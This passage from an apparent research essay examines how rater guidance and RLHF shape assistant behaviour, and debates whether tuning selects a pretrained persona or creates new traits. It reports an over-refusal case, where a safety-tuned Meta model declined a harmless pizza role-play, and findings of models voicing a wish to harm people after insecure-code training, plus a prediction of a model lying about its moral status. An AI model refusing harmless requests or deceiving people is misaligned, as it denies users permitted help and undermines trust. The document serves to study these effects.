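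Experiments on instructions are rarer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared a control group with raters who had been taught to judge behavior by one of two criteria: how much reward it collected, or how far it fell short of the best possible behavior. Teaching either criterion made raters' choices fit it significantly better. When raters learned in one setting and judged in another, only teaching the reward criterion still showed a clear effect. Guidance can therefore change what raters choose, though the effect may not carry over to new cases. The study compared raters' labels, not how a chat assistant trained on them behaves.

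*AIR* (2025) changed one part of a preference dataset at a time and trained the same starting model on 30,000 pairs each time. That design is right for isolating the raters' effect, but the annotators were models rather than people, and the "instructions" the study varied were users' requests rather than guidance on how to judge.

Studies that change only the written guidance for human raters, then train an assistant on each set of judgments, are hard to find. Anthropic's sentence about preferring the less evasive answer applied to an evaluation, and OpenAI never tested its suspicion about humility. The test proposed earlier for InstructGPT, with and without the humility sentence, would be fairly simple. Researchers would need a plain answer and a hedged answer of similar quality for each of several thousand prompts, and would randomly assign raters to one version of the guidance. A third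 group with the same guidance as the first would show how much two sets of judgments differ by chance.

If raters go from choosing hedged answers 50% of the time to 55%, a study needs about 1,600 judgments per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. At three minutes per judgment, that is 80 hours of work per group. The real number would be higher because judgments from the same rater tend to be similar, but the labeling would still be a small expense for a company with thousands of contractors.

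Repeating the test with a second base model would separate the instruction's effect from that of pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of swap to find the source of models' irrational biases. It trains different pretrained models on each other's instruction data and checks whether each bias follows the data or stays with the pretrained model. Under the RLHF formula, if both base models train against the same reward model, the humility sentence should multiply the odds of a hedge by the same factor in each. A factor of 2.7 would raise the hedging rate from 10% to 23% in one model and from 40% to about 64% in another. A very different result would mean that the sentence's effect depends on the base model.

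### Selecting a character or creating a trait

Researchers disagree about what the ratings do to the model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers. On this view, when raters reward a polite refusal, the model learns what kind of person would give that answer and becomes more like that person in general.

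Their best evidence is that training can have effects far outside its subject. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, so that the model was only following instructions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had been shown no examples of this. If a description alone can do this, published instructions or constitutions could shape later models without any rater applying them.

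The selection view also explains some self-descriptions that nobody seems to have asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Anthropic's shorter post, *persona selection model*, says that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" and that developers don't have to work to instill it. If so, rules like Sparrow's remove a habit that came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that this could backfire. A model trained to deny that it has moral status might come to represent a character who believes it does have moral status and is lying. They present this as a prediction and give no measurement.

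Some of Meta's results fit the selection view. Its model quickly learned to write safe answers that were often more detailed than the average rater's, which is hard to explain as copying. One prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza who is invited out for a slice. Five of the six models played along, but the one trained on all the safety data replied that it wasn't appropriate to discuss such opinions "in a professional setting". The prompt was harmless, but a prim character who refuses risky requests might well answer it that way.

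The strongest reason to think that raters do more than select a character is that they can make a rare behavior common. No character in ordinary English text says "underscore" as often as the tuned models that Juzek and Ward studied, or brings goblins into so many explanations. A defender of the selection view could reply that these behaviors exaggerate a character's existing habits. The two sides may then be describing the same change in different words, since RLHF multiplies the odds of what the starting model already does.

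Demonstrations and reward models differ more clearly in their effect on behavior that the starting model almost never shows. OpenAI's RLHF run for InstructGPT sampled 256,000 answers. A habit that occurred in one answer per million would probably not have appeared, in which case the reward model could not have reinforced it. Demonstrations are a more likely source of a new trait, because a rater can write a sentence that the model would never have produced. "I'm just an AI" could have entered Llama 2-Chat this way, and so could ChatGPT's disclaimer.

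Marks and colleagues concede that later training can add to what a model learned in pretraining. Some of a tuned model's internal representations are new, and small models have apparently learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They call the strictest version of their view, in which tuning only updates the model's guess about who is speaking, "somewhat too strong". One of their tests also complicates that view, because tuning changed what the model wrote even when it was not writing the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless math problem and a request to help poison a city's water, and had it continue the user's text. It wrote that the coin had come up for the math problem 88% of the time, and for the poisoning 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually put such tosses at about 50%.

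The two explanations are also becoming harder to separate. Marks and colleagues point out that pretraining text now includes information about earlier assistants, which influences the characters that new models imitate. Some of what looks like a natural default in a 2026 base model may therefore reflect the preferences of people who rated answers in 2022. Llama 2's pretraining text ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so its base model would be a cleaner starting point for the missing experiment than any recent one.
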